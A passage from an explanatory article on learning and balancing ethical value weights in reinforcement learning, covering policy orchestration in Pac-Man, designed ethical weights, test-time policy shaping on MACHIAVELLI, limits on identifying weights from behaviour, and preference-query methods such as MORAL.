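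A rough calculation explains most of this. Before training the ethical policy, Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled the recovered weights to about the same overall size as the game's points, which puts the weight on eating a ghost at about -930. The combined reward for eating a ghost is -930λ + 200(1 - λ), which is positive when λ is below about 0.18 and negative above it. The observed tipping point is slightly higher, probably because the calculation ignores estimated future rewards and other differences between the two policies. The jump happens for the same reason as the driver's sudden switch between the two routes.

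The tipping point depends on the size of the ethical reward, so a λ of 0.22 doesn't mean that ethics counts for 22 per cent of the decision. Doubling that reward would move the tipping point to about 0.10 by the same calculation. Mistakes in the recovered weights move it too. With the demonstrator's true proportions, the calculation would give about 0.25 or slightly more. To choose λ sensibly, a user therefore has to try several values and watch what the agent does.

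For moderate values above the tipping point, the agent follows the task policy until it eats a capsule, uses the ethical policy while any ghost is scared, and then returns to the task policy. This is sensible because the agent can't break the norm by playing for points when no ghost is edible.

This result is less impressive because the chosen context, the distance to the nearest scared ghost, almost signals that the norm applies. The experimenters write that they kept the context this small to highlight the switching. In a hospital or an office, recognizing that a norm applies is often the hardest part, and the machine can't be given a single number that indicates it.

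### The weight that IRL leaves to the user

IRL recovers the weights inside the ethical reward, such as the weight on ghosts. It doesn't recover λ, the weight of the ethical reward relative to the task, though λ may be more interesting to someone who wants to know a person's priorities.

The demonstrations did contain information about this balance. The simulated demonstrator gave up 200 points every time it left a scared ghost alone, and would have done so even for several times as many points. With λ at 0.2, an agent that learned from this demonstrator eats as many ghosts as it can, because the user's choice has overruled the demonstrator's. This can be reasonable when the demonstrators are poor at the task, but the resulting balance is the user's and is not evidence about the demonstrators.

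Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, present the same method and results, and both papers leave learning λ from demonstrations to future work. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, whose team includes two of the original researchers, get part of the way. They assume that the task reward is known and look for the penalties that explain the rest of the demonstrator's behaviour:

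demonstrator's reward = task reward - penalties

Glazier and colleagues fit the penalties with the maximum-entropy model, so a penalty goes up if the model breaks a rule more often than the demonstrator did. The penalties are subtracted from the task reward, so they are in the same units. In their grid world, a horizontal or vertical step loses 4 points and breaking a rule loses 50, so a demonstrator with this reward would walk up to 12 extra steps to avoid breaking a rule. The penalties therefore give the exchange rate between ethics and the task that λ is supposed to supply.

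The exchange rate is right only if the demonstrator is about as consistent as the model assumes. As in the route example, a more consistent person looks like someone with larger weights, and here part of the difference would appear as larger penalties. The tests don't establish how serious this problem is. They used simulated demonstrators on 9 × 9 grids, where each move had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. With more demonstrations, the method missed fewer real rules and wrongly inferred fewer false ones. These error rates are based on the estimated probability that a move is off limits, so they test the exchange rate only indirectly.

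Glazier and colleagues compute one policy for the task reward alone and another for the task reward minus the penalties. They then choose the balance between the two themselves, varying the weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The second policy already reflects the demonstrator's trade-off, so giving any weight to the first moves the agent away from that trade-off.

One way to combine the policies is to take a weighted average of their action probabilities. This is the same as tossing a biased coin at every step to decide which policy acts, with the same bias in every situation, and it rules out some natural choices. Suppose the task policy takes three actions with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the ethical policy takes them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second action is a decent compromise, which people tend to favour. But its averaged probability is 1/3 for any weights,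 so at least one of the other two actions is always at least as likely.

As an alternative, they use a psychological model of deliberation, in which attention moves back and forth between the task and the rules before each move. This model can favour the compromise. In 100 random grid worlds, it reached the goal in fewer steps and with fewer violations than averaging did. The study involved no human participants, so the "human-like" in the paper's title rests on the psychological theory behind the model. The researchers planned experiments with people as a next step.

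Later work by overlapping teams developed the orchestrator further without learning λ. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes an orchestrator that chooses between a quick solver, which relies on past experience, and a slower one that deliberates. It chooses based on the solvers' track records, the quick solver's confidence and the time remaining, balancing speed against care. *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) also combines orchestration with a cognitive model. MORAL, by Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, does learn how to weigh its rewards, but by asking a person questions.

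### Data, rewards or policies

Policy orchestration combines ethics with the task at the last possible stage, after each has its own policy. Noothigattu and colleagues describe two earlier stages at which a designer could combine them.

| Stage | Procedure | Where the balance is set |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Record games played by the task policy, mix them with the ethical demonstrations, and run IRL on the mixture | The share of each kind of demonstration |
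| Reward | Recover the ethical reward by IRL, add it to the task reward, and train one policy on the sum | The weights in the sum |
| Policy | Train two policies and switch between them | λ in the orchestrator's payoff |

They prefer the policy stage because it makes the agent more transparent. At each step, an observer can see which policy is acting and, because the orchestrator is so simple, why that policy was selected. The policies themselves may still be hard to understand, since an observer can know that the ethical policy chose a left turn without knowing why.

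Combining at the data stage seems to be the least transparent option. The mixed data come from two agents with different aims, but IRL treats the data as one agent's behaviour. The recovered weights then describe an imaginary demonstrator somewhere between the two, and don't show which preferences came from the ethical examples.

The reward stage is more transparent than Noothigattu and colleagues suggest. Anyone can read the weights, and because the total reward is a sum, a designer can track each action's expected ethical reward and task reward separately. An observer could then see that the agent turned left because the ethical gain outweighed a small loss of points, which is more informative than knowing only which policy chose the action.

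A single policy trained on the summed rewards can also plan ahead. The task policy learned in a game where capsules lead to edible ghosts, so it may go out of its way to reach one. The orchestrator then switches to the ethical policy, and the detour is wasted. An agent trained on the summed rewards would learn that ghosts are not worth eating and would use capsules only for protection. Noothigattu and colleagues report results only for the policy stage, so the Pac-Man test doesn't show how much this matters.

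### Ethical weights set by design

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) combine ethics and task at the reward stage but reject learning the ethics from demonstrations. They argue that observing people teaches a machine human habits, which may not be ethical, and that some norms must hold without exception, such as that a robot sent to buy something should never steal it. So they write the ethical reward by hand and calculate how large its weight must be for ethical behaviour to be the best choice.

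Their example is a person on the way to work who finds rubbish blocking the path. Throwing it aside is quick but may hit someone else, and taking it to a bin is slower. The individual reward is 20 for arriving and -1 for every step before that. The ethical reward is -1 for hitting the other person and 1 for using the bin. The individual weight is fixed at 1, and the convex coverage set contains three policies:

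| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Ethical weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | -0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hit anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The calculation requires only the two policies with the highest ethical returns. They tie when 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 7, and using the bin is best at any larger weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1, and a standard learning algorithm learned to use the bin. They also prove that a large enough weight always exists if the problem is finite and fully ethical behaviour is possible.

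The weight of 7.1 is just above the minimum that makes ethical behaviour optimal in this particular game, and doesn't measure how much anyone cares about civility. An observer who saw a real person use the bin could conclude only that their weight was at least 7, and for someone who would never consider throwing rubbish at people, there may be no correct finite weight. The weight also guarantees ethical behaviour only in the game it was calculated for. If the reward for arriving at work and the penalty for each step both doubled, the required weight would rise to 14, and an agent with a weight of 7.1 would go back to throwing the rubbish aside without regard for other people.

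*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several ranked values. In its example, a self-driving car has to put safety before comfort, and comfort before reaching its destination (achievement). The method returns weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. With these weights, the car drives around pedestrians and bumpy areas, and its achievement return falls from 10 to 6.

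Safety ranks first but has the smallest weight. A modest weight is enough because running into a pedestrian subtracts 10 points from the safety reward, while each extra step subtracts only 1 point from achievement. An observer who recovered these weights exactly and read them as a ranking would conclude that the car's designers cared least about safety.

Computation time also grows quickly with the number of values, because the calculation requires the relevant part of the convex coverage set. In one series of artificial environments, the average time was 49 seconds with five values and almost five hours with seven.

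### Changing the balance after training

Policy orchestration and the designed ethical weights both fix the balance before or during training, so changing it requires retraining. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026) adjust it after training, using a method they call test-time policy shaping. They use MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which the player often gains by lying, stealing or hurting others. Labels mark the kinds of harm each choice involves.

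The task policy comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on the points in a game. In place of an ethical policy learned from demonstrations, Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels. Each classifier estimates whether an action involves one kind of harm, such as killing or deception, and they were right about 89 per cent of the time on average. The method converts a classifier's scores into action probabilities that favour harmless actions, and mixes them with those of the task policy:

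π(a) = (1 - α) P_task(a) + α P_ethical(a)

This is the same averaging that Glazier and colleagues tested, so it too amounts to a biased coin toss at each decision. The user sets α and can change it at any time without retraining.

The researchers tested the method on ten games. The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and violations and power-seeking on a scale where an agent making random choices scores 100. The two rows with α are averages over agents that each tried to avoid one kind of harm.

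| | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Task policy alone | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| α = 1 (classifier alone) | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Ethical penalty during training | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 |

At α = 0.5, violations fall by 62 and power-seeking by 67, the figures that Mujtaba and colleagues highlight. But the agent also loses almost half its points and commits about as many violations as an agent that chooses at random. Much of the improvement may come from disrupting the task policy. Scoring well in these games takes long sequences of deliberate choices, and these sequences are interrupted when a classifier that ignores points makes half the choices.

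The last row of the table shows an older method, which lowers the estimated value of harmful actions while the agent is still learning. It removes most of the excess violations and keeps 93 per cent of the points, probably because an agent that learns with the penalty can plan high-scoring routes that avoid harm. For overall totals, training with the penalty seems clearly better when retraining is possible.

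Test-time shaping reduces a single targeted harm more than training with the ethical penalty does. With α at 0.5, the agent that targeted intentional harm scored 75 on it, compared with 114 for the penalty-trained agent. With α at 1, the agent that targeted killing scored 50 on it, compared with 102. Mujtaba and colleagues also used the method to make penalty-trained agents commit more violations, so the agent's ethics depend on whoever controls α.

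Reducing one harm can increase another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because deception is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. Someone therefore has to decide how much deception is acceptable to prevent a killing. When a user targets several harms, the method weights them equally, and Mujtaba and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work.

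## Why behaviour often leaves the weights undetermined

Taking route 2 instead of route 1 shows only that the driver's efficiency weight is less than 8/3 times the sustainability weight, or below 0.727 if the weights add up to 1.

Seeing the driver turn down another option narrows the range. Suppose a country road is also available, scoring -2.4 on efficiency and -1.0 on sustainability, and the driver still takes route 2. Compared with route 2, the country road loses 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.2 on sustainability. If the efficiency weight is w, turning down the country road makes sense only if 0.3w is at least 0.2(1 - w), so w must be at least 0.4. The range for w is then 0.4 to 0.727.

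| Efficiency weight | Best route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Country road | -2.4 | -1.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.727 | Route 2 | -2.1 | -1.2 |
| 0.727 to 1 | Route 1 | -1.8 | -2.0 |

The driver's behaviour changes only when a weight crosses a threshold. The efficiency weight could rise from 0.41 to 0.72 without changing the route, but a further rise of 0.01 would send the driver through the city centre.

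Every option that a person turns down adds one condition:

w1 (V1(chosen) - V1(rejected)) + ... + wm (Vm(chosen) - Vm(rejected)) ≥ 0

Additional conditions can never widen the range of possible weights, but many don't narrow it. For example, turning down a route that scores -2.0 and -1.8 shows only that w is below 0.857, which the observer already knew. If the driver always takes the best of the same three routes, a year of drives gives the observer no more information about w than a single drive.

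The conditions also assume that the observer knows what the options were. If flooding had closed the country road, or the driver had never heard of it, the driver's choice would not support the lower limit of 0.4. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) in which mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward. Such mistakes seem easy to make about ethical choices. An employee who keeps quiet about a colleague's fraud may put little weight on honesty, or may not know that the company has a confidential way to report it.

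### Values that rise and fall together

In Roadworld, the road-network test by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the method reproduced the agents' routes exactly but got some of their weights wrong, even though it had access to their full policies. This happened because two of the three values, sustainability and efficiency, nearly always favour the same route. Cars in the simulation use less fuel on faster roads, so a route that saves time usually saves fuel as well. But faster roads are less comfortable, so comfort favours slower ones.

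The extreme case is easy to work out. If the sustainability score of every road segment were exactly k times its efficiency score, the weighted sum would be

(w_eff + k w_sus) R_eff + w_com R_com

and only the combined weight in brackets could affect a choice. No behaviour on that road network could show how the driver divides it between time and fuel. The correlation in Roadworld isn't perfect, but the results follow this pattern. The table shows five of the ten simulated agents, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

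| True weights | Recovered weights | Sustainability plus efficiency, true | Sustainability plus efficiency, recovered | Agreement on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 98.1% |
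| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 98.3% |

Across all ten agents, the estimated combined weight on sustainability and efficiency is off by at most 0.08, while estimates of individual weights are off by as much as 0.22. So the method recovered fairly well how each agent weighted comfort against the other two values together, but not how the agent divided the remaining weight between those two.

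The agents in the first and last rows drive almost identically, although one gives no weight to fuel and the other gives it as much weight as time. Over 1,000 trips, the first agent's average totals for sustainability, comfort and efficiency were -6.798, -8.991 and -4.819, and the last agent's were -6.796, -8.993 and -4.819. Their behaviour therefore provided little information about their weights.

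The close match between the recovered and true weights in the last row may be partly luck. Each search starts from random weights, and the published figures are averages over ten searches. If each search stops at the first weights that reproduce the routes, the average will tend towards equal weights, which are this agent's true weights. The agreement figure also varied more between searches for this agent than for any other, which suggests that some individual results were less accurate than the average.

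The last column shows results from the same test on random pairs of trajectories that was used for the firefighters. The first agent's 95 per cent is the lowest of the ten. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the recovered weights generalise well, which is fair for predicting preferences between typical trips. But the pairs on which the weights disagree probably include many where saving fuel conflicts with saving time, and those pairs matter most for finding out whether the agent cares about sustainability. If these agents switched to electric cars, which can use less energy at low speeds, the recovered weights could send the first agent down slow roads to save energy, even though it ignores sustainability.

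Ethical values probably overlap in the same way. Telling a customer about a fault in a product is honest, considerate and good for the company's reputation, so a seller who always does it could be doing it for any of these reasons.

### Trade-offs that the demonstrator never faced

Noothigattu and colleagues tested their IRL algorithm on 100 Pac-Man games played by the task policy, whose true reward they knew, before applying it to the ethical demonstrations. The last column of the table rescales the recovered weights so that winning is worth 500 again.

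| | True weight | Recovered weight × 1,000 | Recovered weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.44 | 8.8 |
| Winning | 500 | 138.80 | 500 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 282.49 | 1,018 |
| Losing | -500 | -949.17 | -3,419 |

Noothigattu and colleagues call the recovered weights "almost equivalent" to the true ones in terms of the optimal policies they produce, but report no measurement of this. The recovered weights are badly wrong as a description of the player, because they make eating a ghost worth about twice as much as winning, when it is really worth 0.4 times as much.

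Both can be true because the player rarely has to choose between eating a ghost and winning. It can eat ghosts along the way and then win, so its games contain little evidence about how it would weigh one against the other.

The weights on winning and losing have a related problem. Every finished game ends in one or the other, so adding the same amount to both weights raises every game's total equally and changes no decision. Discounting makes this only approximately true. The player's decisions depend on the gap between the two weights. The true gap is 1,000, or 5 times the weight on a ghost. The recovered gap is about 1,088 in the units of the third column, or 3.9 times the weight on a ghost. The recovered weights are therefore much closer to the truth on the trade-off the player did face, which was whether a ghost was worth the risk of losing.

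Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces several candidate sets of weights, and the designer picks one by looking at the resulting policies. This method also favours weights that produce good behaviour over weights in the correct proportions.

### The effect of units

A range of weights depends on units as much as a single weight does. If the observer halves the unit of travel time, the range for the driver who turned down both route 1 and the country road changes from 0.4–0.727 to 0.25–0.571.

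The units can also depend on options that nobody takes. In Roadworld, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues put the three values on similar scales by dividing each score by the size of the worst path's score for that value. If the city opened a long detour with very high fuel consumption, every sustainability score would shrink, and every driver's sustainability weight would have to grow to explain the same trips.

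When experts supply the value rewards, the units come from their judgements. An expert who says only which of two trips is greener does not fix the unit, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask how much greener it is. They prove that multiplying all the value rewards by the same positive number does not affect the weights, but rescaling only one of them changes its weight. As an easier alternative, they suggest asking people to rate trips on a numerical scale. If raters used the whole scale for comfort but only the middle for sustainability, every driver would appear to care more about sustainability than they do.

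An exchange rate with named units avoids part of this problem. For example, "This driver would accept ten more minutes to save a litre of fuel" stays true whatever scale the observer used. But fairness and loyalty have no units comparable to minutes or litres.

### What one environment can't reveal

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about a reward. They considered three models of behaviour: optimal choice, the causal maximum-entropy model (which soft value iteration computes), and Boltzmann rationality. In a Boltzmann-rational policy, the probability of an action rises exponentially with the total reward that would follow if every later choice were optimal.

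For both noisy models, they proved that the behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, gives a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. For example, a driver might get 5 points for driving onto a bridge and lose 5 for driving off. The points cancel on every trip across the bridge, so the driver's choices stay the same. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

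*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the shaping result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and adds that it holds however rich the data are. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes the reward as only partially identifiable in a single environment, even when the expert's choices are noisy.

This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, since all the rewards that fit a noisy demonstrator rank every policy in the same order. A perfect demonstrator reveals less, because its behaviour identifies the best policies but, except in trivial cases, not the order of the others.

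This ambiguity becomes a problem when someone uses the reward in a new environment. Skalse and Abate show that if actions have even slightly different effects there, or if later rewards count for slightly more or less, some rewards that fit the old behaviour disagree about the new environment as much as any two rewards can. The bridge example suggests why. With discounting, the bonus and the deduction cancel only at one particular discount factor, and a slightly different factor leaves a remainder that is small compared with the bonus. Since the bonus can be as large as one likes, the remainder can still outweigh everything the driver really cares about.

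These theorems cover all possible rewards, but a weighted sum of known value rewards is far more limited. It can't include a huge bonus for bridges unless one of the values already rewards bridges. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can reduce the ambiguity. For example, reward can't be moved between outcomes when each value reward depends only on the state and the action.

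Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour in a noisy demonstrator if, from any starting point, switching between them changes every policy's total weighted reward by the same amount. Adding the same amount to the weights on winning and losing in Pac-Man does this, and so does moving weight between two perfectly correlated values.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) analyse this more limited case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward in their study is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert's choices are noisy. They calculate how sensitive the expert's policy is to changes in the weights in each direction. If the policy isn't sensitive at all to changes in one direction, no number of trajectories from that environment can determine the weights in that direction.

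With only routes 1 and 2, the driver's weights have one such direction. Raising the efficiency weight by 0.8 and the sustainability weight by 0.3 leaves the gap between the routes unchanged.

### When noise and variety help

This suggests that much of the pessimism can be answered, because real people are inconsistent and face many different situations, and both reveal more about their weights. Villin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that demonstrations in just two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

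The three routes show how useful inconsistency can be. Suppose a driver with weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability follows the maximum-entropy model. The driver takes route 1 on 33 per cent of days, route 2 on 40 per cent and the country road on 27 per cent. In this model, the logarithm of the ratio between two shares equals the gap between the two routes' weighted totals. Using unrounded shares, this gives two equations:

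0.8 w_sus - 0.3 w_eff = 0.2 (route 2 against route 1)

0.3 w_eff - 0.2 w_sus = 0.4 (route 2 against the country road)

Adding them gives 0.6 w_sus = 0.6, so the sustainability weight is 1 and the efficiency weight is 2. No other weights fit.

A perfectly consistent driver with the same priorities takes route 2 every day, so the observer can never narrow the range of 0.4 to 0.727. For the inconsistent driver, a year of daily trips would be enough to estimate the efficiency weight with a typical error of about 0.03, when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

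However, noise helps only if the options vary in the right way, so routes 1 and 2 alone were not enough. The country road helps because it trades time against fuel at a different rate. The Roadworld agents faced many different situations, but time and fuel rose and fell together in nearly all of them.

The simulated firefighters faced frequent conflicts between their values and made noisy choices, and their recovered weights were almost exact. The road agents differed in both respects, so the two tests can't show which difference mattered more.

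Choices also provide little noise from which to estimate the weights on some of the most important values. If a person never betrays a friend, their behaviour gives only a lower limit for their weight on loyalty. Other choices are too rare to provide reliable frequencies, because few people decide more than once or twice in their lives whether, for example, to report a colleague.

An observer who can change the situation has an advantage. Villin and colleagues select the environments they expect to be most informative. However, their guarantee covers only how well the recovered reward performs across the available environments, so any part of the weights that makes no difference in those environments may remain undetermined. They also assume that the observer knows how noisy the expert is. If that assumption is wrong, their bound on the loss grows in proportion to how far the expert falls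 short of the assumed behaviour.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Inconsistency is informative only if it has the form that the model assumes. Suppose the driver with weights of 2 and 1 used to take route 1 every day, and on some mornings still takes it out of habit, without considering the alternatives. On all other days the driver follows the maximum-entropy model. An observer who doesn't know about the habit would recover these weights, even with unlimited data:

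| Days on which habit decides | Efficiency weight | Sustainability weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.84 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.68 | 0.51 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 4 | 1.22 | -0.17 | none |

The observer takes the extra trips through the city centre as evidence that the driver doesn't mind burning fuel. If the driver acts out of habit on a quarter of days, it even looks to the observer as if the driver prefers to waste fuel. More data would increase the observer's confidence in these figures but not their accuracy.

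Skalse and Abate prove general results about how much error each model can tolerate. The Boltzmann-rational model still leads to the best policy if, in each situation, the person takes every available action some of the time and the best one most often. If the driver follows habit on one day in 20, route 2 is still the most frequent choice, and the recovered weights still rank it first. At one day in 10, route 1 becomes the most frequent choice, and the recovered weights rank it first instead.

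Getting the whole ranking of policies right is much more demanding. Both noisy models can then tolerate an error about how consistent the person is, but no other error, and the perfect-choice model can't tolerate any. Under the perfect-choice model, a driver who takes route 1 on Monday and the country road on Tuesday would need an efficiency weight that is both at least 0.727 and at most 0.4, which is impossible.

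Motives that the model leaves out cause similar errors. If a driver takes the country road for the view, the observer can explain this choice only by a high sustainability weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people consider factors other than the listed values only to break ties, and they note that their model omits personal needs and goals. The reward recovered in the Pac-Man check also omits a factor, since the game deducts a point for every step but none of the reward's four features counts steps.

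An observer can also mistake impatience for a difference in values. Suppose someone is just willing to give up 1 point of comfort now to gain 2 points of sustainability ten steps later. If they discount each step by a factor of 0.9, their weight on sustainability must be about 1.4 times their weight on comfort. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 would conclude that it is only 0.55 times as large. Many ethical choices require giving something up now for a later benefit, so this mistake would make impatient people look less ethical than they are.

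Skalse and Abate find that even the smallest error in the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the reward. That seems too pessimistic for weights on known value rewards. In the comfort example, a slightly wrong factor gives a slightly wrong ratio. But researchers usually pick the factor for convenience, so it could be off by as much as the difference between 0.9 and 0.99.

Tests like the firefighter one can't reveal such problems, because the simulated agents follow the assumed model. Skalse and Abate point out that human data differ observably from data generated with the standard models. They also cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves.

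Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't learn both a person's weights and how that person makes decisions from the same behaviour without further assumptions. A driver who takes route 2 most often may have weights of 2 and 1 and tend to choose well. But a driver with weights of -2 and -1, who wants trips to be slow and wasteful and tends to choose badly, would take each route exactly as often. Skalse and Abate summarise the proof as showing that preferring the simplest overall explanation doesn't rule out absurd solutions. The observer needs other evidence about how the person makes decisions, such as the driver's remark that on some mornings they take the old route without thinking.

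## Asking questions to narrow the weights

An observer can question the driver instead of waiting for informative trips. The driver's past choices place the efficiency weight w between 0.4 and 0.727, a range with a midpoint of about 0.56. So the observer describes two imaginary routes, one 0.44 better on efficiency and 0.56 worse on sustainability than the other. The faster route's score minus the greener route's is 0.44w - 0.56(1 - w), or w - 0.56. If the driver picks the faster route, w lies between 0.56 and 0.727, and if the driver picks the greener one, w lies between 0.4 and 0.56, so either answer roughly halves the range.

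The next pair of routes should tie for a driver whose efficiency weight is in the middle of the remaining range. A driver with a weight of 0.667 would pick the faster route when the tie is at 0.56, pick it again at 0.64, and switch to the greener route at 0.68. These three answers narrow the range to 0.64–0.68, and ten would narrow it to a width of about 0.0003. Choosing each question based on earlier answers is a form of active learning.

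Random questions are much less efficient. If their tying points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about two thirds lie outside the range of 0.4 to 0.727, so the observer already knows the answers to those questions. Once the range is only 0.04 wide, 24 out of 25 random questions are wasted.

Questions can also cover choices that a person rarely faces, such as whether to report a colleague. If saving time nearly always saves fuel on a road network, a question can describe a trip where it doesn't. But the choices are imaginary, so the person loses nothing by answering carelessly.

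### Allowing for wrong answers

Halving the range works only if every answer is right. Suppose the driver mistakenly picks the greener route on the first question. The observer discards everything above 0.56, including the true weight of 0.667. The driver then picks the faster route every time, and the range narrows toward 0.56 from below. The observer ends up with an efficiency-to-sustainability ratio of about 1.3 when the true ratio is 2, and the narrow range makes the wrong estimate look precise.

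Such slips may be common, because a question near the tie is a hard one. The usual way to allow for them is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(w·V(A)) / (exp(w·V(A)) + exp(w·V(B)))

w·V(A) is short for the weighted total of trajectory A, w1 V1(A) + ... + wm Vm(A). The formula is the maximum-entropy model for a choice between two trajectories. In the first question above, the routes' weighted totals differ by 2 × 0.44 - 0.56 = 0.32 for a driver with weights of 2 and 1, so the driver picks the faster route only 58 per cent of the time.

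With answers this unreliable, the observer needs a probability for each possible set of weights. After each answer, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, multiplying each by the probability of the answer under those weights and then rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose the observer thinks that weights of 2 and 1 (efficiency first) and weights of 1 and 2 (sustainability first) are equally likely. The driver then prefers a road that is 0.4 better on efficiency and 0.4 worse on sustainability. This answer is 60 per cent likely under the first pair and 40 per cent likely under the second, so the observer's probability for the first pair rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Five such answers in a row raise it to 88 per cent.

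How much an answer changes the probability depends on the size of the scores. If every score were ten times as large and the weights stayed the same, a single answer would raise the probability to 98 per cent. An observer who assumes the wrong scale therefore learns much too quickly or much too slowly.

### How MORAL works

MORAL, the method of Peschl and colleagues, combines demonstrations with questions. The demonstrations supply the rewards, and a person's answers determine how much each reward counts, which policy orchestration leaves to the user. The method has two stages:

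1. Learn one reward from each demonstrator by adversarial IRL. This trains two neural networks against each other: one tries to act like the demonstrator, and the other tries to tell its actions from the demonstrator's. The second network contains a score for each action, which becomes the reward. The first network becomes a policy that imitates the demonstrator.
2. Learn the weights on these rewards while training the agent:
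   - Start with a probability distribution that treats all non-negative weights as equally likely, provided that their squares add up to at most 1.
   - Train the agent for a while on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average weights under the current distribution.
   - Show a person two trajectories that the agent produced during this training, and ask which is better.
   - Update the distribution by Bayes' rule and the Bradley-Terry formula, and return to training.

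If the task already has a known reward, it joins the list as one more reward with a weight to learn.

Before the second stage, MORAL divides each learned reward by the absolute value of the total that the matching imitation policy collects. A perfect imitation of any demonstrator then scores about 1 or -1 on that demonstrator's reward. Without this step, a single answer could rule out most of the possible weights just because one reward happened to have large values.

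To choose a question, the method looks for the pair of trajectories A and B with the highest value of

min( E[1 - P(A over B)], E[1 - P(B over A)] )

where E is the average over the current distribution of weights. The first term is the share of the distribution that the answer "A" would remove, and the second is the share that "B" would remove. Under the Bradley-Terry model they add up to 1, so the best question is one where both answers seem equally likely. This is the noisy counterpart of halving the range.

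Taken literally, the rule gives two identical trajectories the highest possible score, because either answer is equally likely whatever the weights are, even though the answer would reveal nothing. The simplified formula that Peschl and colleagues use in their calculations, min(1, exp(w·V(A) - w·V(B))), would give such a pair a score of zero. A more principled fix is to choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most, as *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does.

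### What the weights do to the agent's behaviour

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about what training on a weighted sum of such rewards does. It concerns an agent that maximises the weighted reward plus an entropy term, which rewards it for keeping its choices varied. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the best policy π is the one that minimises

w1 KL(π, p1) + ... + wk KL(π, pk)

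Here p1 to pk are the maximum-entropy models of the k demonstrators. Each model assigns a probability to every trajectory. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

For demonstrator i, the divergence equals a constant plus the average of log π − ri summed over the steps of a trajectory. In the weighted sum of these divergences, the log π term appears once because the weights add up to 1, and the rewards combine into their weighted sum. The constants don't depend on the policy, so minimising the total is the same as maximising the weighted reward plus entropy.

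Each weight sets how strongly the agent is penalised for departing from one demonstrator's behaviour. The divergence that measures this departure is large when the agent often does something the demonstrator almost never does, and much smaller when the agent leaves out something the demonstrator often does. The agent therefore tends to avoid whatever any heavily weighted demonstrator avoids.

Minimising the weighted divergences also gives a different result from averaging the policies. It amounts to multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. In the earlier example with three actions, averaging the task policy and the ethical policy could never make the compromise more likely than both of the other actions. Minimising the divergences with equal weights gives the three actions probabilities of 32, 37 and 32 per cent (after rounding), so the compromise is the most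 likely.

In practice the theorem holds only approximately. It assumes that every reward comes from maximum-entropy IRL, but the experiments added a hand-written task reward and multiplied the entropy term by 0.25.

### People before fire

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds, with simulated demonstrators and answers. In Emergency, six lost people stand on a 6 × 6 grid, and a fire extinguisher is in one corner. The agent has 75 steps and earns a task reward of 0.1 for each step it spends at the extinguisher. This reward does not depend on helping the people. MORAL learns a separate reward for that from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained to save as many people as possible.

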